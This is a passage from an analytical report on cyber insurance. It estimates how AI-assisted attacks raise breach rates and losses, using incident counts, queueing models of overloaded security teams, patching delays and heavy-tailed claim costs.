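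GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims on the websites where ransomware gangs name companies they have attacked, 75% more than a year earlier. The gangs choose which victims to list, and those who pay quickly may never appear, so the count depends on what the gangs publish as well as how many companies they attack.

Victim size may explain some of the apparent conflict between these findings. Henderson told Hinton that activity was bigger than ever but not necessarily aimed at the largest enterprises. Ransomware can be disastrous for a 40-person company without looking severe to a firm that also handles attacks on multinationals. Beek's observation is good evidence against assuming that severe breaches rise as fast as intrusions, but weaker evidence that they haven't risen at all, because it comes from one firm, which didn't define "severe".

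### How much of the rise to put down to AI

Meredith Schnur of Marsh told Reuters that AI could account for "a significant number" of the October incidents, citing signs that attackers are using AI tools to find vulnerabilities. Marsh did not say what share, and the counts of confirmed AI use are much lower.

*High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* concludes that attackers have been slower to adopt AI agents than the technology would allow. Kroll had worked on "over a dozen" attacks by AI agents by late October. In the first half of 2026, Resilience had no losses from what it calls AI-specific attacks.

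If AI was involved in 8% of incidents and none of those would have happened without it, AI raised the total by at most 8.7% (0.08 ÷ 0.92). AI could explain all of Rapid7's 41% rise in October only if it was behind at least 29% of that month's incidents. Either AI's share of incidents more than tripled within weeks, or investigators miss most AI use, or something else caused much of the increase.

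Investigators surely miss some. A phishing email carries no mark of who or what wrote it. Allianz Commercial finds that AI doesn't make the top 20 causes in its claims data, but it also believes most insurers aren't set up to track AI's role, as Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports. Definitions matter too. Resilience's category covers attacks such as manipulating a company's AI systems or misusing AI agents. It leaves out a client whose finance chief wired money after a call with cloned voices of the chief executive and a lawyer. (The bank returned the money.)

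The firms reporting the surge also have a commercial interest in it. Kroll sells breach response, so it gains from alarm about breaches. This is a reason to discount the firms' alarming language more than their numbers. Sophos and Huntress also sell security, but they reported no increase.

Other changes may also have raised the counts. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, names newly found critical flaws alongside AI agents as a cause of that demand. Beazley Security counted 36,962 published software flaws in the third quarter, and Hinton's article on the NAIC cites a finding by Cisco's researchers that the number had doubled in a year. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure. Organisations are also getting slower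 at fixing flaws, and had fully fixed only 26% of the critical ones on a US government list of flaws under attack, down from 38%.

AI may also be behind part of this, because researchers and software companies now use it to find flaws. Unlike an increase in attacks by unskilled people, newly found flaws raise the success rate of everyone's attempts, and the effect shrinks as companies install the fixes. Breach rates should partly fall back if flaws drove most of the October surge, but will stay up or keep rising if a rise in low-skill attacks drove it.

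Timing is also a problem for the fraud data. The insurer At-Bay (2026) publishes an index of how often its customers suffer financial fraud, with 2021 set to 100. It suspects that AI contributed to the rise in the index.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-Bay's fraud frequency index | 100 | 140 | 155 | 156 | 158 |

The largest jump came in 2022, but ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year. The index rose by 13% from 2022 to 2025, and by 2% from 2023 to 2025. Any help AI gave fraudsters in those years didn't produce a surge in successful fraud against At-Bay's customers.

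The best evidence that criminals use AI at scale comes from case reports. *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) summarises a September report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. One activist hacker, using stolen access keys, broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Associates of the ShinyHunters gang went from first access to bulk data theft in as little as two to three hours. Anthropic concluded that classes of attacker now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication.

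One hacker broke into 14 of 42 organisations, but a modeller can't use that fraction as a success rate per attempt because each organisation may have faced many attempts. The hacker also chose the organisations, and the figure counts break-ins whether or not they cost the victim anything.

According to At-Bay's guide, Google's threat researchers documented a criminal group that used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a server administration tool. Tidy explanatory comments and an invented severity score in the code showed that the group had used AI. Another group, TeamPCP, used malware it acknowledged was AI-generated and pushed malicious code into more than 5,500 software repositories in under six hours.

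For email attacks, Woods points to EvilTokens, an AI-enabled phishing service that criminals can rent, which Microsoft's security staff analysed in September. It fits the rise in email compromise claims well, but claims had already risen in late 2025 and EvilTokens only emerged in February 2026, so it may have sustained the rise but can't have started it.

Such reports show that AI lets small groups do a great deal, but not how often this happens, because an AI company sees only its own users, and Henderson says the attackers in Kroll's cases used underground models without restrictions. Together, the reports and the claims are evidence that AI contributes to both fraud and intrusion, but nobody has measured how much.

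### The multiplier these data allow

Coalition's figures for estimating the rise in fraud since the 2025 baseline are consistent with each other. If claims for email compromise ran at the 2024 rate for the first half of 2025 and 30% higher for the second, the full-year total is 15% above 2024, as Coalition reported. The late-2025 rate is then 1.13 times the 2025 average (1.30 ÷ 1.15). If claims rose by another 30% during 2026, which is a guess because Woods gives only the direction, the multiplier is about 1.5. Resilience's 24% rise in social engineering claims, a multiplier of 1.24, is between the two.

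For opportunistic intrusion, meaning break-ins through common weaknesses such as exposed devices and stolen passwords, the only recent evidence is the October counts. They range from no change at Sophos and Huntress to a tripling at Sygnia, with a median ratio of 1.6. Two corrections to that median roughly cancel. If customer numbers grew by 10%, the ratio falls to about 1.45. If a quarter of the incidents came from skilled attackers and didn't increase, the remaining 45% rise means low-skill intrusions rose by 60%, which brings the ratio back to 1.6.

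For severe breaches, Rapid7's level count gives 1.0, Beazley Security's quarterly rise gives 1.4, and GuidePoint's count of named victims gives 1.75.

| Rise in successful attacks since 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Opportunistic intrusion | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Severe breaches | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.75 |

Applying the intrusion row to all of the example firm's low-skill attacks gives breach probabilities of 2.0%, 2.9% and 4.9%. These figures assume that October's level lasts a full year. If it lasted only three months and the other nine months matched 2025, the middle multiplier for the year would be 1.15.

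The multipliers are for successes, and they are compatible with much larger rises in attempts. From the formula for λ, the added attempts' relative success rate must be

r = (rise in successes − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

The table shows the value of r that would reconcile each rise in low-skill breaches with the low, middle and high volume multipliers from the expert estimates.

| Rise in low-skill breaches | Attempts doubled | Attempts up fivefold | Attempts up twentyfold |
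|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Attempts could therefore have risen twentyfold only if nearly all of the added attempts have failed so far. The example firm's 7.7% breach probability assumed five times the attempts at an equal success rate, which would require a larger rise in breaches than even Sygnia saw in October.

At-Bay thinks AI has so far mainly helped attackers who were already competent, which would put r near 1 or above it. The ransomware figures suggest a lower r. GuidePoint counted a record 112 active groups in the third quarter, yet figures that Resilience cites from Check Point, another security company, show the ten largest groups taking about 71% of victims, up from 57% a year earlier. If both counts are right, there are more groups and most of them achieve little. At-Bay's count of the groups behind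 its ransomware claims rose from 16 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of newcomers, because an insurer with more claims will come across more groups even if the total number stays the same.

An insurer with a large enough portfolio can test these values against its own claims. A thousand firms like the example would have about 29 breaches a year if low-skill breaches rose 1.6 times and 35 if they doubled. A count of 29 can vary by about ten either way by chance, so one year of claims from a thousand firms can't distinguish the two. That would take a year of claims from roughly 3,600 firms, and more if breaches cluster. A thousand firms are enough to distinguish either from a fivefold rise, which would produce 80 breaches.

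## When defenders run out of capacity

So far e, the change in the success rate of attempts, has depended on the attackers' skill and how much AI helps them. It also depends on how busy the defenders are, and it rises once there are more attempts than they can check.

Some defences need almost no extra resources to handle one more attempt. An email filter checks the second million messages as reliably as the first. Multi-factor login, which asks for a code or a device as well as a password, stops a criminal who has only the password, whether they try one account or ten thousand. Other defences take up staff time in every case, because someone has to look at the alert, install the patch or investigate the break-in.

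Automated defences have held up fairly well. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, and attributes this to better automated controls. But attackers moved to the telephone. Voice phishing reached 11% of intrusions, and some groups call IT help desks to get around multi-factor login, so a person has to decide whether to let them in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found phishing unchanged at 16% of breaches, so the fall isn't universal. In simulated attacks, people clicked 40% more often when the lure came by voice or text message than by email.

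Verizon also found that most AI-assisted malware used well-known techniques. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malware examples, so existing detection tools have a good chance of recognising new versions. For attempts that automatic defences handle without a person, a modeller can multiply the volume by m and leave the success rate unchanged. Attempts that reach a person need a separate calculation.

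### How a queue builds up

Take a team that works around the clock and can clear 100 alerts a day, which is 14.4 minutes of work per alert. Suppose that alerts arrive at random, that some take much longer than others, and that the team handles them one at a time in order. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average time from an alert's arrival to its clearance is

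time in days = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

| Alerts per day | Average time to clear one | Share that take more than 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes | Almost none |
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 0.1% |
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 4% |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19% |
| 99 | 24 hours | 72% |
| 110 | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

Delays become long well before the team reaches capacity, because alerts come in clumps and analysts can't use idle time in the morning to handle alerts that arrive in the afternoon. Going from 50 alerts a day to 90 adds about two hours to the average delay, and going from 90 to 99 adds nearly 22 hours more.

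The table uses eight hours because attackers also take time between steps. Some criminals only break in, then hand the access to another group that steals data or installs ransomware. The median time before that hand-off was more than eight hours in 2022, according to Kutscher. By then, a team with 90 alerts a day would have looked at nearly all of them, while a team with 99 would not yet have looked at most of them.

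In 2025 the median time between the first group's break-in and the second group gaining access was 22 seconds, too fast for any human team to respond, whatever the volume. This figure understates the time defenders have, because hand-offs are this fast mainly when the first group installs the second group's tools during the original infection, and the second group still needs time to do damage. But the time in which a response is useful has clearly become shorter, so a team becomes overloaded at a lower volume.

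At 110 alerts a day, the backlog grows by ten a day. After a month it holds 300 alerts, or three days' work. Most teams have some reserve. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), a study of alert inspection, cites earlier work in which analysts spent 80% of their effort on alerts and the rest on reports, training and writing detection rules. Managers at the US Army Research Lab said that in a surge they would use the other 20% first, then some of their own time, then on-call staff. Using the 20% raises capacity by a quarter, so the team in the table could handle 125 alerts a day for a while, but its analysts would have to put off reports, training and new detection rules.

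### Saturation in the breach model

Suppose that 10,000 of the attempts behind the example firm's low-skill breach rate need human review each year, and that the firm can review 12,000. That is about what two analysts can do if each spends six hours a day on alerts, 250 days a year, at 15 minutes per alert. Each reviewed attempt succeeds 1.5 times in a million (0.015 ÷ 10,000). Let k be how many times as often an unreviewed attempt succeeds. Then

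low-skill breach rate = 0.0000015 × (reviewed attempts + k × unreviewed attempts)

With k = 10 and attempts doubled to 20,000, the firm reviews 12,000 and leaves 8,000 unreviewed. The reviewed attempts contribute 0.018 breaches a year and the unreviewed ones 0.120. The total is 0.138, about nine times the old rate.

| Attempts needing review | Low-skill breach rate, unlimited capacity | Low-skill breach rate, capacity of 12,000 | Breach probability, capacity of 12,000 |
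|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 2.0% |
| 12,000 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 2.3% |
| 15,000 | 0.023 | 0.063 | 6.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.138 | 13.3% |
| 50,000 | 0.075 | 0.588 | 44.7% |

The result depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured well. If review stops a share d of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, then k = 1 ÷ (1 − d), so k = 10 means that reviewers catch 90% of them. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on an instant-payment system, assumes that an analyst catches 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorises the payment. Doubling the attempts would then multiply the example firm's rate by 6.5 for takeovers (k = 6.7) and by 3 for scams (k = 2.2). The shares are assumptions, but they suggest that overload raises the rate of break-ins by a larger factor than the rate of scams, because reviewers miss more scams even when they have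 time to check them.

A rise in attacks adds proportionally less to a team's workload when the team already handles many false alarms. Suppose the firm also reviews 20,000 harmless alerts a year and has the capacity for 36,000 alerts in total. As before, it starts at 83% of capacity, but doubling the attacks now raises its workload by only a third, to 40,000. If it misses the same share of harmless and harmful alerts, 2,000 of the 20,000 attempts go unreviewed, and the breach rate rises to 3.8 times its original level instead of nine times.

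Some firms are already past their threshold. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which security teams ignored 62% of all alerts. Many of those alerts were probably harmless. But if the example firm already missed 62% of real attempts, its baseline of 0.015 would include the effect of overload, and doubling the attempts would multiply the rate by only about 2.5. The ninefold increase applies to a firm that starts just below its threshold.

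A short surge can also exceed the team's capacity when the annual total does not. If attempts triple for 30 days and then return to normal, the year's total is 11,644, still below the capacity of 12,000. But during the surge the team can review only 986 of the 2,466 attempts. If late reviews are worthless, this 16% rise in annual attempts raises the year's breach rate to 2.5 times the baseline. Modellers should therefore compare attempts with capacity weekly or daily.

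The claims and incident counts suggest that few firms are like the example firm. With k = 10 and no false alarms, an increase of just 24% in attempts would produce a 1.6-fold rise in low-skill breaches, the middle case for intrusions. Either attempts have barely risen, which is hard to reconcile with cheaper tools, or most firms have more spare capacity, more false alarms or a smaller k than the example assumes.

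### How overloaded the people checking alerts are

Alert volume varies too much to set one typical threshold for when defenders run out of capacity. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of AI in security teams, cites figures of about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest, though other sources put the top of the range well above 10,000. The paper notes that no standard benchmark exists. Some counts include every raw warning, while others include only those that reach a person.

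Surveys show that security teams are strained but don't measure how much. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a survey of more than 1,800 security professionals by ISACA, a professional association. In 2026, 58% called their team understaffed, up from 55% the year before. If the earlier sample was about as large, the three-point rise could be chance. The survey also found that 49% had open positions and 55% struggled to keep qualified people, so most teams can't add reviewers quickly when attacks surge.

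*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) points to earlier studies and surveys in which the volume and variability of alerts overwhelmed human reviewers, causing backlogs, late investigations and missed incidents. None of this work measures how much more often attacks succeed when nobody reviews the alerts, which is the number a modeller needs most. The best measurements of overload come from patching, where software records when a flaw appeared on a machine and when it went away.

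### Patching against exploitation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. According to CyberScoop, Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws on it. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

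Multiplying the number of flaws by the days they stay open gives a measure of exposure. Eleven flaws open for 32 days each make 352 flaw-days, and 16 open for 43 days make 688, nearly twice as many. This measure is rough because it multiplies medians and because outsiders can't reach every flaw. Flaw exploitation started 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, making it the most common way in for the first time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) gives an earlier Verizon figure of 20%.

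Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records over four years. The number of instances (one flaw on one system) linked to CISA's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Abbasi cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on the speed of any process that depends on human checks and approvals.

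The figures don't show a fixed limit on patching. Instances rose 78% in the last year, from 295.8 million, and the number closed within 28 days rose about 59%, from roughly 216 million to 343 million. A team at a fixed limit would have closed no more than before. Organisations closed about 55% of the added instances within 28 days, compared with 73% of the previous year's. In the first year of the data, they also closed only about 55% within 28 days, although the load was less than a seventh as large. Organisations are therefore patching more instances, but a smaller share of them as the load rises. Part of the rise in instances may come from Qualys having more customers or watching more machines, since flaws per organisation rose only 45%. Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap, and Qualys sells that automation.

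Patching speed matters only relative to how soon attackers exploit a flaw. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) includes a series in which the average time from a flaw's publication to its first exploit fell from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in early 2026. The newest figures are too short because the data end on 1 July 2026 and omit 2026 flaws first exploited after that date. Mandiant's estimate of the average for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning exploitation began before a patch existed. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull that average below zero.

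Both series still suggest that exploitation has become faster. For flaws from 2019 to 2021, the median time to exploitation was around 550 days, so a firm that patched in 43 days was ahead of most attackers. Once exploitation takes less time than patching, a further speed-up adds little. A firm that takes 43 days to patch is exposed for 43 days if attackers start when that period begins, and for 50 days if they start a week earlier. Most of the harm from faster exploitation has already happened, and further harm will come mainly from more flaws and slower fixes.

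Doubling the attacks on a firm gives it more alerts to review but no more flaws to patch. Only newly found flaws add to the patching queue, so a patching backlog belongs in e, even if the number of attempts hasn't changed.

Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* reports a forecast by FIRST, an association of incident response teams, of about 66,000 new flaws in 2026. Beazley Security counted nearly 37,000 in the third quarter alone, which suggests that the forecast will prove too low. But FIRST found that only about 7% were on CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited or had at least a 10% predicted chance of exploitation, and that the number worth urgent patching had stayed close to flat. If that holds, a team that chooses the right flaws to patch doesn't need more people.

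That advice is good, but it can miss flaws that attackers exploit quickly. *Certifying Ghosts* found that 42% of the flaws attackers exploited within a day had a predicted chance of exploitation below 10%. A team following the filter would have set those aside until CISA listed them, when attackers were already using them. Atkinson accepts FIRST's point but concludes that the scarce resource is the ability to tell which flaws matter. That has become hard, as the US government's vulnerability database shows. Its analysts added details to nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have prioritised flaws under attack and flaws in important software, leaving the rest without scheduled analysis.

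### When there are no responders left

A firm that finds an intruder usually calls a specialist, but specialists can run out of capacity too. *From Hype to ROI* leaves critical incidents out of its model because it assumes that the firm hands them to an outside response team. That assumption failed for some victims in October 2026. On 29 October Sygnia turned away as many companies as it had between January and June, chief executive Guy Segal told Reuters. They included an American firm facing a ransom demand and a cryptocurrency company. Segal gave no numbers, so the half-year total could be small. But Palo Alto Networks also described "an acute capacity crunch" across the industry, and SentinelOne worked on more incidents in October than in any earlier month, Claims Journal reports.

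Responders can run out of capacity even when incidents don't increase. Sophos's billed hours rose 23% while its incident count stayed flat. If the rise reflects harder cases, the same staff can handle about 19% fewer of them (1 ÷ 1.23 = 0.81). It could also reflect customers buying more help per case, in which case it would be little evidence of reduced capacity.

A shortage of responders makes each intrusion more likely to cost money, and so to count as a breach under the definition used here, but it doesn't make intrusions more likely. Suppose low-skill attackers get into the example firm 0.06 times a year, and responders stop three-quarters of those intrusions before any loss, which gives the baseline of 0.015 breaches a year. If half of the intrusions find no responder in time, the breach rate becomes 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.0375, which is 2.5 times the baseline with no change in the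 number of attempts. Because responders serve many firms, the shortage also affects all of them in the same weeks, which matters for an insurer's worst years.

There is little direct evidence that response got slower before October. Intruders stayed undetected for a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 11, but Kutscher puts this down to better evasion. Espionage cases and those involving North Korean operatives posing as IT workers, which had a median of 122 days, probably account for some of the rise. Organisations were the first to find the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43%, a sign of better detection.

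### AI for defenders, and queues for attackers

AI can also review alerts. One system that *A Graph-Based Approach* describes learns from analysts' past decisions, dismisses clearly harmless alerts and moves serious ones up the queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes models that rank alerts so that analysts see the most valuable ones first. If the ranking is good, the alerts a team never reaches are the least dangerous, so k falls. The survey's examples of planning under limited capacity come from simulations, which it says use simplified models of analysts and threats.

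In ISACA's survey, 87% of teams used AI, and 41% of those used it to automate threat detection and response, up from 32% in 2025. That rise is too large to be due to chance.

An AI reviewer helps an overloaded team a great deal even if it makes some mistakes. Suppose AI takes half of the example firm's 20,000 attempts and wrongly lets through 5% of those a person would have checked properly. People can handle the other 10,000, so the low-skill breach rate is about 0.037, compared with 0.138 without the AI. The AI would have to let through 80% of its share to do no better than leaving 8,000 attempts unreviewed. However, its mistakes may come in groups, because if one style of attack fools it, every attempt in that style gets through. An average error rate doesn't show this.

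The gain is less certain for patching. *Demystifying the Mythos* argues that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to a fix, because attackers mostly use known flaws that organisations are slow to patch. Atkinson replies, in effect, that the slow part is testing a patch, scheduling it and installing it everywhere, not writing it. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 US government competition, automated systems found 18 real flaws and patched 11. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, fewer than 1% of the flaws found had a patch by the time of its first report in May 2026.

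Attackers can run out of capacity too. Segal describes a gang that told a paying victim to wait, which is surprising because collecting a ransom should be the last thing a gang would postpone. This may have been a negotiating trick, but if the gang really was too busy, its limited capacity would hold down the number of costly breaches, whereas defenders' limited capacity raises it. For example, if gangs can work through 100 intrusions a month and unskilled newcomers give them 300, about 200 wait, and the number of costly breaches stays at 100 however many more break-ins occur. That would produce the pattern Rapid7 reported, in which minor intrusions rose while severe incidents stayed level.

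The wait gives some defenders enough time to find the intruder. How long the limit lasts depends on which jobs still need a person. Criminals have already automated the hand-off between groups, as the fall from eight hours to 22 seconds shows. They may automate negotiating and moving the money next.

Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Reuters that he was wary of the idea of AI-assisted hackers overwhelming defenders, and the flat counts at Sophos and Huntress are consistent with his caution. A model therefore shouldn't apply a saturation penalty to every firm.

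### Finding a firm's threshold

The threshold is the volume multiplier at which the team has no time left:

threshold = (yearly capacity − false alarms) ÷ attempts that need review

For the example firm, the figure is 1.2 without false alarms and 1.6 with 20,000 of them. The firm should know from its own records how many false alarms and attempts it gets, but its capacity is harder to determine.

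Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, estimate a security team's capacity using only the times when tickets opened and closed. They split the record into periods in which the backlog behaved consistently, then simulated queues with different numbers of staff and different speeds until the simulated backlog matched the real one. They tested this on a logistics company's security tickets from 2019 to early 2025 and compared the results with its staffing records.

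The method did well in the two stable periods, estimating 33.7 tickets a day against an actual 33.1, and later 13.9 against 15.4. In the unsettled months between them, it estimated 32.9 when the company was closing 23.6, an error of 39%. The 4–9% errors in the paper's summary exclude those months. A surge in attacks would also be an unsettled period, so it is safer to fit the model to calm months and be wary of its estimates during a surge.

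Closures also measure capacity only when there is a backlog. A team that could clear 100 alerts a day will close 50 if only 50 arrive. The logistics company's closures fell by more than half while its staff stayed near 110 and its backlog shrank, so the fall probably reflects fewer tickets as well as slower work. The safest estimate is the highest number of closures the team sustained for several weeks with a backlog. A firm that has never had a backlog can multiply its analysts' available hours by the number of alerts each clears in an hour, as in the two-analyst calculation above.

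A queue can grow without more attacks. In 2025 the logistics company's open tickets rose from around 100 towards 500, which the researchers attributed to a new and very sensitive detection tool. An earlier spike came from a system change that locked staff out of their encrypted computers. The modeller should count alerts only from detection rules that haven't changed, and check whether closures have stopped rising while arrivals keep rising.

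The average time to close a ticket can look good while a team is falling behind, because it excludes open tickets. In the Qualys data, the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days in 2025, while the share of flaws open after 28 days rose by eight percentage points. A better measure is the share of alerts still open after a fixed time, such as eight hours, or of flaws still open after 28 days. For new flaws, Atkinson recommends tracking how long the firm takes to decide whether it is affected, separately from how long the fix takes.

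A single firm can't confirm from its own breaches that it has crossed the threshold, because even at a low-skill rate of 0.138 a year it would expect only one such breach in about seven years. An insurer can confirm this across many firms if it asks applicants how many alerts they receive and what share they review within a day. If attempts doubled, 300 firms like the overloaded example would have about 43 breaches in a year, and 300 with spare capacity would have about 10. Comparing the two groups would also give the first good estimate of k, once the insurer had allowed for other differences between them, such as size.

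## From breach probability to expected loss

A firm whose breach rate quadruples will pay four times as much only if the added breaches cost as much as the old ones. To allow for the difference, actuaries use the frequency-severity model, which treats a year's loss as a random number of breaches, each with a random cost:

S = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

N is the number of breaches in the year, each Y is the cost of one breach, and S is the total cost. If every cost comes from the same distribution and the costs don't depend on N, the expected loss is the breach rate times the average cost per breach, as before.

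Suppose a low-skill breach costs the example firm $60,000 on average and a skilled one $1 million, and low-skill breaches become five times as common.

| | Breaches per year | Average cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, before | 0.015 | $60,000 | $900 |
| Low-skill, after | 0.075 | $60,000 | $4,500 |
| Skilled, before and after | 0.005 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Total before | 0.02 | $295,000 | $5,900 |
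| Total after | 0.08 | $118,750 | $9,500 |

The breach rate quadruples, but the expected loss rises only 61%, because the number of skilled breaches hasn't changed. Before the increase, skilled breaches were a quarter of the firm's breaches and 85% of its expected loss.

The firm will almost never lose close to $9,500 in a year. It loses nothing in most years and a great deal in a few. If breaches arrive independently, the variance of the yearly loss is the breach rate times the average squared cost of a breach. If each breach costs the average for its type, the standard deviation is about $71,000 before the surge and $72,600 after it. The surge makes some loss much more likely, but the worst years are still those with a skilled breach.

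### Why the attack types stay apart

An analyst who pooled the two types would multiply the new breach rate of 0.08 by the old average cost of $295,000 and get $23,600, about two and a half times the right answer. Pooling works only while the mix of attacks stays the same, and a rise in low-skill attacks changes it.

Coalition's claims for 2025 show how much claim types differ. The table combines Coalition's average costs with the claim rates that Risk & Insurance reported. The "other claims" row is the remainder after subtracting the three named types.

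| Type of claim | Claims per 100 policies | Average cost | Cost per policy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47 | $27,000 | $127 |
| Fraudulent transfers | 0.42 | $141,000 | $592 |
| Ransomware | 0.32 | $269,000 | $861 |
| Other | 0.33 | about $63,000 | $206 |
| All | 1.54 | $116,000 | $1,786 |

A fivefold rise in email compromise alone would raise the cost per policy by 28%. The same rise in ransomware would nearly triple it.

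Awiszus and colleagues also recommend splitting firms into similar groups and modelling each type of attack within each group. Finer splits make the firms in each group more alike but leave fewer claims for each estimate. They also warn that the number and cost of breaches may not be independent, and cite a study of hacking in which firms with more breaches tended to have worse ones. Weak defences would explain both the frequency and the severity. Suppose one firm has a breach rate of 0.01 and an average cost of $50,000 per breach, and another has 0.03 and $150,000. Multiplying the two firms' average rate by their average cost gives an expected loss of $2,000 per firm, but the true average is $2,500.

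### Choosing a cost for each type

Most of Coalition's policyholders are small firms. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses 69,683 US claims from several insurers, for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025. It puts the median loss from an email compromise in the mid-$50,000s, about twice Coalition's average. This seems odd, because a few huge losses usually pull an average above the median.

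Verizon and Coalition define the category differently. Verizon includes payments that criminals redirect by altering invoices, while Coalition files many of those under fraudulent transfers. Combining Coalition's two categories gives an average of about $81,000. Verizon also leaves out claims on which the insurer paid nothing and set nothing aside, and 45% of the claims in its data had no recorded payment. Multiplying a rate that counts every claim by a cost that covers only paid claims could overstate the expected loss by a factor of up to 1.8.

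The cost of data theft is harder to estimate because theft is often part of a ransomware claim. Coalition found that ransomware attacks with stolen data cost more than twice as much as those without. At least 70% of its ransomware claims involved theft, so the claims with theft probably averaged around $300,000 or more.

The cost of stolen data depends heavily on how many people the data covers. Chubb describes a case in which a smaller company's security software largely stopped criminals from encrypting its computers, but they still copied records on more than 4 million people. The claim came to $4.7 million, including $2.4 million to notify those people and $1.2 million for credit monitoring. An unskilled intruder who reached the same database could have caused the same loss.

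Discussions of breach costs often use a much larger figure, IBM's average, which is now nearly $5 million (Hemenway, 2026, *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average*). That average covers data breaches, not the whole range of frauds and small intrusions. Multiplying it by the example firm's breach rate would give an expected loss of about $100,000 a year, 17 times the figure above.

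The example's $60,000 is a little below Coalition's $81,000 for email compromise and transfer fraud, which allows for breaches too small to become claims. The $1 million for a skilled breach is less certain. In Verizon's data, only about 2.5% of claims from firms with under $25 million in revenue cost that much. The example firm's overall average of $295,000 is between Chubb's 2025 averages for small American firms ($141,931) and mid-sized ones ($758,784).

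The headline result depends on the cost of skilled breaches, because a low-skill surge raises expected loss by a larger percentage when they cost less. If skilled breaches cost $400,000 instead, the firm's average breach costs $145,000, close to Chubb's figure for small firms. The fivefold rise in low-skill breaches then raises the firm's expected loss by 124%, from $2,900 to $6,500.

### What the retention does

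Suppose the example firm has a $25,000 retention and each type of breach always costs its average amount. The insurer then pays $35,000 for a low-skill breach and $975,000 for a skilled one. The rise in low-skill attacks increases the insurer's expected cost by 39%, from $5,400 to $7,500 a year, and quadruples the firm's expected uninsured cost, from $500 to $2,000.

With a retention above $60,000, the insurer wouldn't notice the surge at all under this assumption. The firm would bear the whole increase.

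Real breaches vary in cost, which makes the insurer's increase larger. If four low-skill breaches in five cost $10,000 and the fifth costs $260,000, the average is still $60,000. But the insurer now pays nothing for the four smaller breaches and $235,000 for the large one, an average of $47,000 per breach, so its expected cost rises 51%. An insurer therefore needs the whole distribution of costs, not just averages, to price a retention.

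### Heavy tails

Half of the paid claims in Verizon's study cost more than $83,000, a tenth more than $920,000, and one in forty more than $5 million. Verizon deliberately withholds the average but says it is in the seven figures. That is more than ten times the median, so a small share of claims accounts for most of the money, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed.

Malavasi and colleagues modelled the Advisen events by assuming that, above a high threshold, the chance of a loss exceeding x shrinks roughly in proportion to x^(−τ). The tail index, τ, measures how quickly large losses become rare. If τ is 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. If τ is below 1, they are less than ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the step before. The expected loss is then infinite.

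Cyber losses are close enough to this for it to be a practical problem. In Verizon's data, the cutoff for the largest 2.5% of claims is about 5.4 times the cutoff for the largest 10%. Claims above the higher cutoff are four times as rare, so τ = ln 4 ÷ ln 5.4, or about 0.82.

Two points on a curve can't prove that the average loss is infinite, because the curve may bend beyond $5 million. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, is a milder alternative because its average is always finite, but it doesn't match the data. When fitted to the median and the $5 million mark, it gives an average of about $740,000. That is below Verizon's seven-figure average, so the largest claims must be bigger than it predicts.

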